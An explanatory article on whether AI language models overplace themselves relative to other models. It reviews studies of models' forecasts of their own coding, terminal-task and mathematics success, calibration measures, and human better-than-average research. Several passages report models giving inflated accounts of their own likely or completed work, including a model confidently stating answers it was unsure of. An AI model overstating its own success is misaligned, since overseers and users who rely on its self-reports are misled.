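# Whether AI Models Rate Their Own Chances of Success Above Those of Other Models, and What This Shows

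## What it means for a model to rate itself above average

The better-than-average effect is the tendency of most members of a group to rate themselves above the group's average or median. Psychologists have documented it in people since the 1970s, in areas such as driving, teaching and leadership. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can similarly estimate how likely they are to succeed at a task and how likely another model is. Researchers can then check these estimates by running both models on the task, whereas they can rarely check a person's rating of their own honesty or charm.

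Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, used 1,140 Python problems from a benchmark called BigCodeBench. For each problem, before a model had written any code, they asked it for the probability that it would succeed, and separately they had it attempt the problem. The average of those probabilities is the model's *own forecast*, and the share of problems it solves is its *success rate*. We could extend this design by also asking the model how likely another model is to solve each problem. The average of these answers is its *peer forecast*. If the other model then attempted the same problems, we could compare the first model's two forecasts with both models' success rates.

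The peer in such a question can be a particular model or AI models in general. For example, in *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models the same questions about "you" and about "capable AI agents in general".

Suppose the model forecasts a success rate of 80% for itself and 70% for its peer, and both then solve 60% of the problems. The word "overconfident" covers several different errors, and this model has made at least two of them. It overestimated its own success rate, and it rated itself above a peer that did equally well.

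### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three things that psychologists had been calling overconfidence. *Overestimation* is a forecast higher than the result. A student who thinks she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz, but got three, has overestimated her score. *Overplacement* is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when a student guesses that she got the best score in the class but half the class did better. *Overprecision* is too much certainty that a belief is accurate. When researchers ask people many questions, such as how long the Nile is, and request ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answers, the ranges tend to be too narrow and contain the right answer less than half the time.

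Moore and Healy found that roughly 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and only 5% overplacement. But a search for "better-than-average" turned up another 146 articles.

Overestimation and overplacement have simple formulas:

overestimation = forecast − success rate

overplacement = (own forecast − peer forecast) − (own success rate − peers' success rate)

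In the example, the model overestimates its own success by 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points and overplaces itself by (80 − 70) − (60 − 60) = 10 points. The overplacement formula subtracts the real difference in success rates so that a model that really is better than its peers doesn't count as biased just for rating itself better.

Rearranging the terms shows that overplacement equals a model's overestimation of itself minus its overestimation of its peers, which here is 20 − 10 = 10. Changing a few of the numbers shows how much the two errors can differ.

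| Own forecast | Peer forecast | Own success rate | Peers' success rate | Overestimation of itself | Overestimation of peers | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 60 | 60 | +20 | +10 | +10 |
| 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| 60 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| 80 | 70 | 70 | 60 | +10 | +10 | 0 |

A model that forecasts 80% coding success for every model, including itself, when the true rates are lower, is too optimistic but does not favour itself. A model that correctly forecasts 60% for itself but only 50% for its peers still overplaces itself because it underrates them. A model that forecasts 80% for itself and 70% for its peers, when the true rates are 70% and 60%, overestimates both rates by the same amount, so it gets the gap right.

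Evidence of overestimation is plentiful, but it is not evidence of overplacement. For example, *AgentTime* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 overestimated their own scores on a programming benchmark by 20 points on average when they had no access to the official tests. Nobody can compute overplacement from these self-ratings alone.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of overplacement to language models and measured it as the difference between overconfidence about oneself and overconfidence about others. To represent others, they told a model to take on the persona of a randomly chosen person, an expert or a layman, answer the questions in that role, and estimate its confidence. Because the same model produced every answer, the comparison is between a model and its impressions of people, and does not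 show how a model rates itself against other models.

In people, overestimation and overplacement often run in opposite directions. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 ten-question trivia quizzes each, of varying difficulty. After each quiz, before seeing any scores, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly selected earlier participant. On the hard quizzes, where the average score was 0.71 out of 10, they overestimated their own scores by 0.79 of a question but placed themselves 1.36 questions too low relative to the other person. On the easy quizzes, where the average was 8.86, they underestimated their own scores by 0.22 and placed themselves 0.48 too high. The two errors had a correlation of −0.64 across the 18 quizzes. Moore and Healy attribute this pattern to people knowing less about others' performance than about their own. A researcher who tests only hard tasks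 may find overestimation and wrongly conclude that the same people think they are better than others.

Overprecision is harder to isolate because researchers usually ask for confidence one item at a time, as about 74% of the overestimation studies that Moore and Healy reviewed did. An example is "Is absinthe a liqueur or a precious stone, and how sure are you?" Someone who is too sure of being right on such a question has both overestimated their performance and been too certain of what they know, and no analysis of that answer can separate the two. Barkan and colleagues asked about each coding problem in the same way.

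The solution is to ask about the whole set of possible scores. Moore and Healy's students gave a probability for every score from 0 to 10, so they could express strong confidence that they had done badly or weak confidence that they had done well. They were still overprecise. The ranges that should have contained the true score about 90% of the time contained it 73% of the time, on both easy and hard quizzes.

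A researcher can measure a model's forecast of its own success by averaging the probabilities it gives for single tasks, or by asking how many tasks out of a hundred it will solve. People show more overconfidence when they give probabilities for single answers than when they estimate how many they got right, and models' answers may also differ between the two methods. A fair comparison of a model's forecasts for itself and for other models therefore needs to use the same method for both.

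### Calibration and discrimination

Overestimation is an average over a set of tasks, so it can hide differences between tasks. Two further properties describe forecasts task by task. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, a well-calibrated model solves 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. *Discrimination* is how well forecasts separate the tasks a model will solve from those it will fail, regardless of the forecasts' average level.

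A forecaster can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose a model will solve six of ten tasks. A forecaster who gives every task a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the tasks succeed, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which tasks to give the model. A forecaster who gives 90% to each of the six successes and 80% to each of the four failures discriminates perfectly, because every success has a higher forecast than every failure. But the average forecast is 86%, which is 26 points too high.

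Researchers usually measure calibration with the *expected calibration error*. They group the forecasts by level, find the absolute gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The forecaster that always answers 60% has an error of zero. The other forecaster has gaps of 10 points on six tasks and 80 points on four, so its error is 38 points.

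The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet. You draw one success and one failure at random and bet that the success had the higher forecast. AUROC is how often you would win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every success had a higher forecast than every failure.

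AUROC depends only on the order of a model's forecasts, so adding ten points to every forecast leaves it unchanged, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. A model can therefore have a high AUROC and still rate itself too high. Expected calibration error measures the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy but not their direction. For that reason, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), which Moore co-wrote, also reports average confidence minus accuracy. Its 11 models were 88% confident on average and right on 79% of questions, though this overall gap hides underconfidence on easy tests.

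Real models behave like milder versions of both invented forecasters. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports strong discrimination but poor calibration across several model families. In the other direction, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence a model states with a signal based on the consensus of its behaviour. The two had calibration errors of 0.036 and 0.043, which is not a statistically significant difference, though the figures come from different sets of questions. But the consensus signal had more than double the *resolution*, a measure of how well forecasts separate cases with different success rates.

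None of these measures compares a model with other models. A model could have perfect calibration and discrimination about its own work and still overplace itself by underestimating other models' chances of success.

### The better-than-average effect in people

Psychologists ask people to compare themselves with others in four main ways. People rate themselves against the average person on a single scale, rate themselves and the average person on separate scales, say whether they are above or below average, or estimate the percentage of others they match or beat. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) pooled 124 published articles that used these methods. The articles covered 291 samples and more than 950,000 people, all but about 45,000 of whom were in five very large studies.

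The overall effect was 0.78 standard deviations. On a single scale, the average self-rating was 0.78 standard deviations above the midpoint; on two scales, the effect is the average gap between the ratings divided by the standard deviation of that gap. Psychologists conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect appeared with all four methods, ranging from 0.62 for percentages to 1.00 for the forced choice between above and below average. Some of the variation comes from wording, including through focalism, the habit of giving too much weight to what one knows about the person the question focuses on. Researchers have found the effect in students, professors, prisoners and truck drivers. It is weaker in East Asian samples than in European American ones, at 0.40 against 0.98 in studies that tested both.

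People's tendency to rate themselves above average is weaker for abilities (0.51) than for personality traits (0.89), and abilities are the better comparison for AI models working on tasks. Zell and colleagues also recalculated their results on the assumption that journals had strongly favoured positive findings, and under the harshest version of that assumption the effect for abilities fell to 0.09. In seven samples that covered both easy and hard abilities, people rated themselves far above average on the easy ones (1.10) but below average on the hard ones (−0.52).

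These numbers describe how people rate themselves and others, and don't measure how good anyone actually is. Zell and colleagues deliberately left out studies that checked comparative ratings against scores on a specific test. The effect is therefore the first bracket of the overplacement formula above, without the second.

Rating oneself above average looks like an error because more people do it than can be right. In a 1981 survey, 93% of American drivers placed themselves in the more skilful half. If the sample was typical of the drivers it was compared with, at most 50% could belong there, so at least 43% were wrong. But up to 50% were right. IESE, a Spanish business school, makes this point in an account of research by Isabelle Engeler and Gerald Häubl, and adds that the drivers who were wrong could have misjudged their own skill, other people's, or both.

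The same arithmetic holds for AI models. Suppose every model in a group forecasts its own success and the average success of all the others on the same tasks. The actual differences between each model's success and the average of the others must average out to zero across the group. If the forecast differences average above zero, then at least one model overplaces itself. This average doesn't show which models do so, and judging any single model still requires the four numbers.

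Forecasts alone can show whether AI models give themselves better odds of success than they give their peers. To tell whether a model that does this is misjudging itself, we also need to know the models' actual success rates and what information that model had about itself and the others when it answered.

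## Comparing a model's forecast of its own success with its results

Calculating overplacement requires four numbers, including the model's forecast of its own success and its actual success rate. Researchers have compared these two on tasks ranging from trivia questions to unsolved problems in mathematics.

### Forecasts before the attempt

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, made this comparison on terminal tasks, in which a model operates a computer by typing commands, for example to repair software or configure a server. Before each task, they showed the model only the task description and asked for its chance of success as a number between 0 and 1. Because answers vary between runs, they asked five times per task and averaged the answers. They then gave the model up to 32 attempts at each task, each in a fresh copy of the environment, and used an automatic check to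 decide whether each attempt succeeded. A single attempt per task could not have distinguished a task the model solves half the time from one it always solves.

Suvarna and colleagues tested GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models whose weights anyone can download, and two models small enough to run on a consumer device. The table gives percentages for two benchmarks. Each forecast is the success rate plus the overestimation they report.

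| Model | Benchmark | Own forecast | Success rate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 86 | 73 | +13 |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 77 | 55 | +22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 80 | 42 | +38 |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 77 | 62 | +15 |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56 | 32 | +24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63 | 22 | +41 |

The weakest model overestimated itself most, mainly because the models' forecasts differed much less than their results. On TBLite, the forecasts differed by at most 9 percentage points, while the success rates differed by up to 31. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks, had a success rate on TBLite 13 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but its forecast was 3 points lower. On one task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts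 and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the harder benchmark. All three models lowered their forecasts for it, but their success rates fell further, so each model's overestimate was 2 or 3 points larger.

More capable models can also be far too optimistic when the tasks are hard enough. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It also gave a probability for each. They later excluded 13 that were misstated or already solved. The model's forecasts for the other 87 averaged 62%, and it solved nine, or 10%.

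The forecasts were still useful for choosing problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.71. But their *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.351. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

This 51-point overestimation does not describe the model's forecasts about mathematics in general, because the model picked the problems and left out any it would have rated below 50%. Selecting problems with high forecasts also tends to select those whose forecasts are too high. On the excluded problems, the model might have overestimated its chances by less, or even underestimated them.

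The amount of effort was also loosely defined. The model chose conjectures it expected to settle in one or two focused sessions, then worked through the list over almost three weeks. It had web search, and other copies of the model checked its proofs. A forecast has a definite meaning only if the question specifies how much time and which tools the model will have.

### Keeping a model from solving the task first

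Reasoning models write out their working, often hidden from the user, before they reply. If a researcher asks such a model how likely it is to solve a short programming problem, it can write the whole program in its working before giving an estimate. The estimate is then a judgement of a finished answer instead of a forecast.

Barkan and colleagues set the models' reasoning allowance to zero and told them not to solve the problem and to reply only with a percentage. Their results on the BigCodeBench Python problems therefore describe reasoning models in a weaker form than most people use.

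Another solution is to choose tasks that are too long to solve without acting. A model cannot finish most terminal tasks by thinking alone, because it has to run commands and see the results. With such tasks, researchers can leave reasoning on and withhold the tools until the model has given its forecast.

The prompt for the BigCodeBench forecasts warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake", but every model still overestimated its success rate. Overestimation fell steadily as general capability rose among Anthropic's Claude models, but not among Meta's Llama models or OpenAI's GPT models. Most models were better than chance at telling the problems they would solve from those they would fail.

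### Whether models act on their forecasts

Barkan and colleagues tested whether a model's stated chance of success is connected to anything else it does by offering models paid work. For each contract, a model saw a BigCodeBench problem, stated its chance of solving it, and accepted or declined. A correct program earned one dollar, an incorrect one cost a dollar, and declining cost nothing. Contracts came in sequences of nine, and the model could see its earlier decisions and the results of the contracts it had accepted.

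The researchers built the sequences from 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. For two models released later, they replaced the problems that broke this pattern. They used each of the 2⁹ = 512 ways to arrange solvable and unsolvable problems in nine places once, so half the contracts at every position were solvable. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, as would one that declined them all. A model that predicted its successes and failures perfectly would make 50 cents per contract on average.

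Every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract, despite the failures it had seen. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its forecasts only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It made more money because it took fewer contracts, not because it had become better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones.

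A simple cut-off, such as accepting whenever the forecast is above a certain level, predicted nearly all of the models' decisions. The cut-offs were cautious, so a small drop in forecasts could produce a large drop in acceptances. The close match between forecasts and decisions is some evidence that the forecasts are estimates that models use. But each model gave its forecast and its decision in the same short reply, so it may have chosen the decision to fit the number it had just written.

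A model's internal activity may also contain information about its chances that its stated forecasts leave out. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained simple statistical predictors, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity before it answered whether the answer would be right. Across five open models, the probes' calibration error was 18 points lower than that of the stated forecasts on factual questions and 20 points lower on logic questions, but only 1 point lower on mathematics. Some of this advantage is expected because the probes were trained on graded answers and could learn the model's success rate from them. The probes also improved discrimination, raising AUROC by 0.05 to 0.11, which is stronger evidence that the internal activity contains unstated information.

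Anthropic reported a related problem with finished answers in July 2026. It said it had found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

### Forecasts during and after the attempt

Barkan and colleagues expected a model to judge its chances better once it had started work. They tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. They allowed up to 70 tool calls (actions such as running a command) per task and asked for a new forecast after each call.

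Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their forecasts rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so their discrimination improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Only four of the ten models had significantly better discrimination after finishing the work than after the first step. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others, so switching reasoning off probably doesn't fully explain the overestimation on BigCodeBench.

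*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that work through a task with tools. One agent tried to fix a software problem, and a second agent running the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. Before the attempt, the second agent could read the code but not run or change it. During the attempt it saw a record of the work so far, and afterwards it saw the proposed fix. The tasks were 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions average 107 lines of changes across about four files. The table shows the average forecasts and success rates as percentages.

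| Model | Before | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | After | After, looking for bugs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 61 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 62 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 47 | 27 |

All three models were far too optimistic both before and after the attempt. Their forecasts dropped during it, and Claude Opus 4.5 was 10 points too pessimistic three quarters of the way through. But the forecasts dropped by nearly the same amount whether the attempt went on to succeed or fail. Claude's fell 46 points on successful attempts and 38 on failed ones. The average forecast moved closer to the success rate, or fell below it, without the models getting better at recognising failure.

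Forecasts made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, with AUROCs of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix makes the reviewer more confident. In one example, the forecasting agent gave a 45% chance beforehand because the task required knowledge of an exact setting in the Chromium browser software. After seeing the fix, it gave an 82% chance, but the fix failed.

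Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates by 12 to 15 points. GPT's estimates fell about equally on working and broken fixes, so just lowering its original estimates would have worked as well or better. Claude's and Gemini's fell more on broken fixes, which suggests that they had found some of the faults, although these differences were not statistically significant either.

In the middle of a task, forecasts rose for the Sonnet models in one experiment and fell for all three models in the other. The experiments used different models, tasks and ways of asking for the forecast. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer and told it to consider signs of confusion. Nobody has yet tested which of these differences matters.

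In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had people and chatbots identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. After a short practice round, each forecast how many they would get right, and after the test they estimated how many they had. On average, people forecast 13.1, got 12.4 right, and afterwards estimated 12.9. ChatGPT forecast 13.2 and got 12.5 right, but afterwards estimated 16.1. Gemini forecast 10 and got about one right, yet its estimate afterwards rose to 14.4.

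In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research, Bittel says that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. That fits the results for the sketches better than those for the other tasks. On 22 trivia questions with two options each, people forecast 11.2 correct answers and got 11.5, but afterwards they estimated 9.7, which is below the 11 expected from guessing. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved closer to its true score of 13.2, from a forecast of 14.8 to an estimate of 13.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet forecast 14.1, got 16.2 and then estimated 15.1, so it underestimated itself both times.

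Newer models also tend to judge their short answers more accurately after giving them than before. Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after answering factual, logic and mathematics questions. Calibration error fell in five of the six comparisons. For Claude on mathematics, it fell from 19 points to 11, and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79. The size of these errors is a poor guide to how the models do on ordinary questions, because Kale limited correct answers to at most 65% of each set. A model that normally gets 95% right and reports 95% confidence would look badly overconfident on these sets. The before-and-after comparison is still informative because both estimates concern the same questions.

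Looking back helped in Kale's experiment but not with software, perhaps because working through a short mathematics problem can reveal whether the answer is consistent. A software fix can look right and still fail tests that the model has not seen.

### Asking for confidence without an answer

Having to answer the questions can also change a model's estimate. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* tested models on ten questions at a time. In one version, the model answered the questions and estimated how many it had got right. In the other, called answer-free confidence estimation, it only estimated how many it could answer, and answered them in response to a separate prompt. On 100 difficult factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, GPT-4o got 36% right in both versions. Its estimate was 78% when it also had to answer, which was 42 points too high, and 25% when it did not, which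 was 11 points too low.

This method helped most where models had been most overconfident. When asked for each answer and its confidence together, Claude 3 Sonnet had a calibration error of 56 points on expert-level physics questions, and the method reduced it to 17. On college biology, where the same model got almost 90% right, the error rose from 4 points to 17. Llama 3 70B did about as well on those questions, and its error rose from 1 point to 17. The researchers acknowledge that their method can make models underestimate their accuracy on easy questions.

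Much of the improvement on hard questions therefore comes from lower estimates overall, which reduce error when the original estimates were too high and increase it when they were about right. GPT-4o was a partial exception, because its estimates followed the difficulty of the questions more closely under the new method and its error on college biology stayed at about 4 points.

These effects are large enough to create a false difference between a model's forecasts for itself and for others. If a model tries the task before rating itself but not before rating a peer, the two forecasts could differ for that reason alone.

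### The missing forecasts for other models

None of these studies asked a model how well it expected other models to do on the same tasks, so they did not measure overplacement. In one case, however, the published numbers are enough to calculate a minimum. Qwen3.5-9B overestimated itself by 38 points on TBLite. GLM-5.2 solved 73% of those tasks, so no forecast could overestimate it by more than 27 points. Overplacement is the difference between the two overestimations, so Qwen3.5-9B would overplace itself relative to GLM-5.2 by at least 11 points, even if it expected GLM-5.2 to solve every task. In that case, it would still be rating itself 20 points below GLM-5.2. The minimum is above zero only because GLM-5.2 is so much better than Qwen3.5-9B, and it doesn't show how a model rates itself against models of equal ability.

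Kaddour and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they had models review each other's fixes for 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own model's fixes an average 74% chance of being correct and Gemini 3 Pro's fixes 51%. Gemini gave its own model's fixes 72% and GPT's 91%. Both rated GPT's fixes higher, which was probably partly deserved, since GPT's success rate on the full 100 tasks was 13 points higher. But the models were rating finished work, and they could give these ratings without expecting the other model to do better or worse on a new task.

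The contract experiment would be a good setting for collecting the missing forecasts, because the models that shared its original set of problems all solved the same ones and failed the same ones. If one of these models gave itself better odds of success than it gave another of them, the whole difference would be overplacement.

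## Why the wording of a comparison can make anyone look above average

People can rate themselves above average without having an inflated view of themselves. When asked "How good a driver are you compared with your classmates?", people tend to think mostly about their own driving. If they drive well, they answer "better than average", even if they would also say that their classmates drive well.

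### Easy skills and hard skills

In 1999 the psychologist Justin Kruger was the first to report the contrast between easy and hard skills described earlier. He asked 37 Cornell University students to estimate what percentage of the students on their course they would outperform at each of four easy skills and four hard ones. Accurate estimates would have averaged about 50% for every skill. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated the study with American online workers, 240 of whom rated the original skills. The table gives the average estimates.

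| Skill | Students, 1999 | Online workers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Using a mouse | 58.8 | 71.2 |
| Driving | 65.4 | 65.2 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| Saving money | 61.5 | 62.9 |
| Telling jokes | 46.5 | 52.4 |
| Playing chess | 27.8 | 41.0 |
| Juggling | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| Programming | 24.8 | 40.7 |

Both groups placed themselves above average on the four easy skills and below average on chess, juggling and programming. Neither group's average rating for telling jokes differed significantly from 50.

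Kruger's students also rated their own skill and their classmates' skill separately, so he could calculate how much weight each rating had in their percentile estimates. The two should have equal weight, because a student ranks higher either by being better or by having worse classmates. But for every skill except using a mouse, the weight on the student's own skill was between 0.61 and 0.96, while the weight on classmates' skill was within 0.25 of zero.

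Korbmacher and colleagues also asked two other groups to rate themselves on easier or harder versions of the same skills. On average, workers put themselves at the 66th percentile for driving an automatic car in their own country, and at the 41st for driving a manual car on the other side of the road in a foreign country. Foreign roads are harder for everyone, so they should not change where the average driver ranks.

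Kruger's explanation was that people start from their own skill and adjust too little for the skill of others. If adjusting takes effort, people with something else on their minds should adjust less. In a later experiment, he found that mental load did increase the bias.

### How unequal weights create a gap

A simple formula describes this kind of judgement:

comparative rating = a × (rating of target) − b × (rating of referent)

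The *target* is the person the question is about, and the *referent* is the person they are compared with. In "How good is Ann compared with Ben?", Ann is the target and Ben is the referent. A comparison is fair when a equals b, and the bias appears when a is larger.

Suppose that positive ratings are good, zero is middling and negative ratings are bad, and that a is 0.9 and b is 0.3. Suppose also that Ann and Ben are equally good at two tasks, and the person comparing them knows it. On the easy task, both get +3, so the comparative rating is 0.9 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = +1.8, and Ann looks better than Ben. On the hard task, both get −3, so the comparative rating is 0.9 × (−3) − 0.3 × (−3) = −1.8, and Ann looks worse.

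Windschitl, Kruger and Simms (2003), in *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions*, tested whether people make this mistake about changes that affect everyone equally. They asked 89 students to imagine wanting to finish in the top half of a class, and to say how various events would affect their chances. In one event, the instructor added 10 points to everyone's final score. Forty-five students thought this would help, 42 saw that it would make no difference, and 2 thought it would hurt. In another, the instructor set an exam meant for graduate students, and 70 of the 89 thought their chances would fall.

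The same thing happened when students were about to compete. Windschitl and colleagues had 50 students meet in pairs for a trivia game and estimate their chances of winning each of 30 categories. Each category had one winner per pair, so accurate estimates would have averaged 50%. Among students who answered in percentages, the average was 63% for easy categories, such as fast food chains, and 19% for hard ones, including 4% for baroque music. All 50 students were more confident about the easy categories than the hard ones.

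A second trivia experiment, with 160 students, shows that people can make this error without thinking they know more than their opponents. The students rated their own and their opponent's knowledge from 1 to 7. For easy categories they gave themselves 4.9 on average and their opponents 5.0, yet those who estimated their own chances of winning put them at 55%. For hard categories the ratings were 2.1 and 2.5, and the estimated chance of winning was 25%.

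### Swapping the target and the referent

There are two main explanations for the unequal weights. Focalism, described earlier, gives extra weight to the target, whoever that is. *Egocentrism*, which does not imply vanity here, is giving too much weight to what you know about yourself, whether you are the target or the referent. People know more about themselves than about others, and that knowledge comes to mind more easily.

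When people compare themselves with others, they are the target, so both explanations predict the same answer. The predictions differ when the question is reversed. The table shows the predictions for the easy task above, assuming that you and Ben both rate +3 and the weights are again 0.9 and 0.3.

| Explanation | "How good are you compared with Ben?" | "How good is Ben compared with you?" |
|---|---|---|
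| Focalism alone | +1.8, so you look better | +1.8, so Ben looks better |
| Egocentrism alone | +1.8, so you look better | −1.8, so you look better |

On a hard task, every sign reverses. If both biases are present, they add up in the first question and partly cancel in the second.

Otten and van der Pligt (1996), in *Context effects in the measurement of optimism in probability judgment*, asked 80 students in one study and 488 in another about ten negative life events. The students were more optimistic about themselves when they compared themselves with others than when they compared others with themselves. A general belief that they were safer than other people would not depend on the order of the comparison, so this difference is evidence for focalism.

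Eiser, Pahl and Prins (2001), in *Optimism, Pessimism, and the Direction of Self–Other Comparisons*, used the same reversal in two studies about exams, with 234 and 179 students. Some students rated their own prospects against those of typical students, and others rated typical students' prospects against their own. According to Windschitl and colleagues, when students compared themselves with typical students, their answers tracked their estimates of themselves but not their estimates of others. When they compared typical students with themselves, their answers tracked both. The influence of others' prospects therefore depended on the wording, as focalism predicts, while the students' own prospects mattered either way, as egocentrism predicts.

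The trivia experiment with 160 students has the clearest numbers. Half the students estimated their own chance of winning each category, and half estimated the other participant's chance. The table gives their average estimates as percentages.

| Question | Easy categories | Hard categories | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that you will win | 55.0 | 24.8 | +30.2 |
| Chance that the other participant will win | 47.9 | 57.0 | −9.1 |

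Students gave their opponents worse chances in the easy categories than in the hard ones. This is evidence of egocentrism, because focalism alone would have had the opposite effect. But egocentrism alone would have made the second difference about as large as the first. If the two biases add, egocentrism accounts for about 20 points and focalism for about 11.

The wording mattered much more for the hard categories. Students asked about their opponent gave the opponent a 57% chance of winning, which leaves 43% for themselves, but students asked directly about themselves said 25%. For the easy categories, the corresponding figures were 52% and 55%.

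Kruger and Burrus (2004), in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, made the swap with 101 students and 36 life events, some common and some rare. Half the students said how likely they were to experience each event compared with the median student, and half said how likely the median student was compared with them. Kruger and Burrus chose the median, the person in the middle, because most people can be above the mean in a lopsided distribution. All the students also gave separate percentage estimates for themselves and for the median student.

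The researchers then correlated each student's comparisons with each of these estimates, holding the other constant. When the student was the target, the correlation was 0.56 with their own chances and −0.10 with the median student's. When the median student was the target, it was 0.30 with the median student's chances and −0.19 with their own. The target's chances counted for more in both versions, which is focalism, but the difference was much larger when the student was the target, which is egocentrism.

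The wording mattered in all four studies, but by different amounts. In the trivia game, students still relied mainly on their own knowledge when the question was about their opponent. In the study of life events, reversing the question was enough to make the other person count for more. Neither bias therefore has a fixed size that researchers could subtract from people's answers.

The size of the effect also depends on who the other person is. Windschitl and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine playing the trivia game against either a stranger or someone they knew well. They estimated their chances against a stranger at 62% for easy categories and 31% for hard ones, compared with 56% and 45% against someone they knew well. This suggests that part of the effect comes from knowing less about other people, which can be a good reason to give less weight to what one does know about them.

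### Comparing one individual with a group

Many studies ask people to compare themselves with "the average student" or "other drivers". Unlike a comparison between two people, such a question compares a specific individual with a vague group.

People favour an individual in such comparisons even when that person is a stranger. *Biases in Social Comparative Judgments* (Chambers and Windschitl, 2004) describes a 1996 study by Yechiel Klar and others in which nursing students judged a randomly selected member of their group. The students thought this person was less likely than the other members to suffer misfortunes such as divorce, although they had no obvious reason to flatter someone picked at random.

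*When standards are wide of the mark* (Giladi and Klar, 2002) found the same pattern in comparisons between objects, which don't affect anyone's self-image. People tended to rate a song picked at random from a set of pleasant songs as better than the others in the set. With unpleasant sets, they tended to rate each item as worse than the rest.

Giladi and Klar proposed that people use the wrong standard. Someone comparing a pleasant song with other pleasant songs also compares it, to some extent, with songs in general, and it does well against that standard. Similarly, a competent driver may say "better than average" partly because driving is something they do well compared with skills in general.

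*When good = better than average*, a 2007 paper by Don Moore, questions the weighting explanation on similar grounds. Moore proposes instead that people asked for a comparison partly report how good the target is in absolute terms. Their answers would then closely follow the target's rating, and a statistical analysis would find a large weight on the target even if people never weighed one side against the other. The formula therefore describes the pattern of answers better than it explains how people arrive at them.

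Attention plays some part. As Korbmacher and colleagues note, later experiments reversed the effect for items in a set by changing when people learned which item they had to judge. *Why the Parts Are Better (or Worse) Than the Whole* presents five experiments that support a further explanation, that people compare an item with the rest of its group on whatever sets it apart. A holiday resort with unusually good beaches would then be judged on its beaches, which are better than those of the other resorts.

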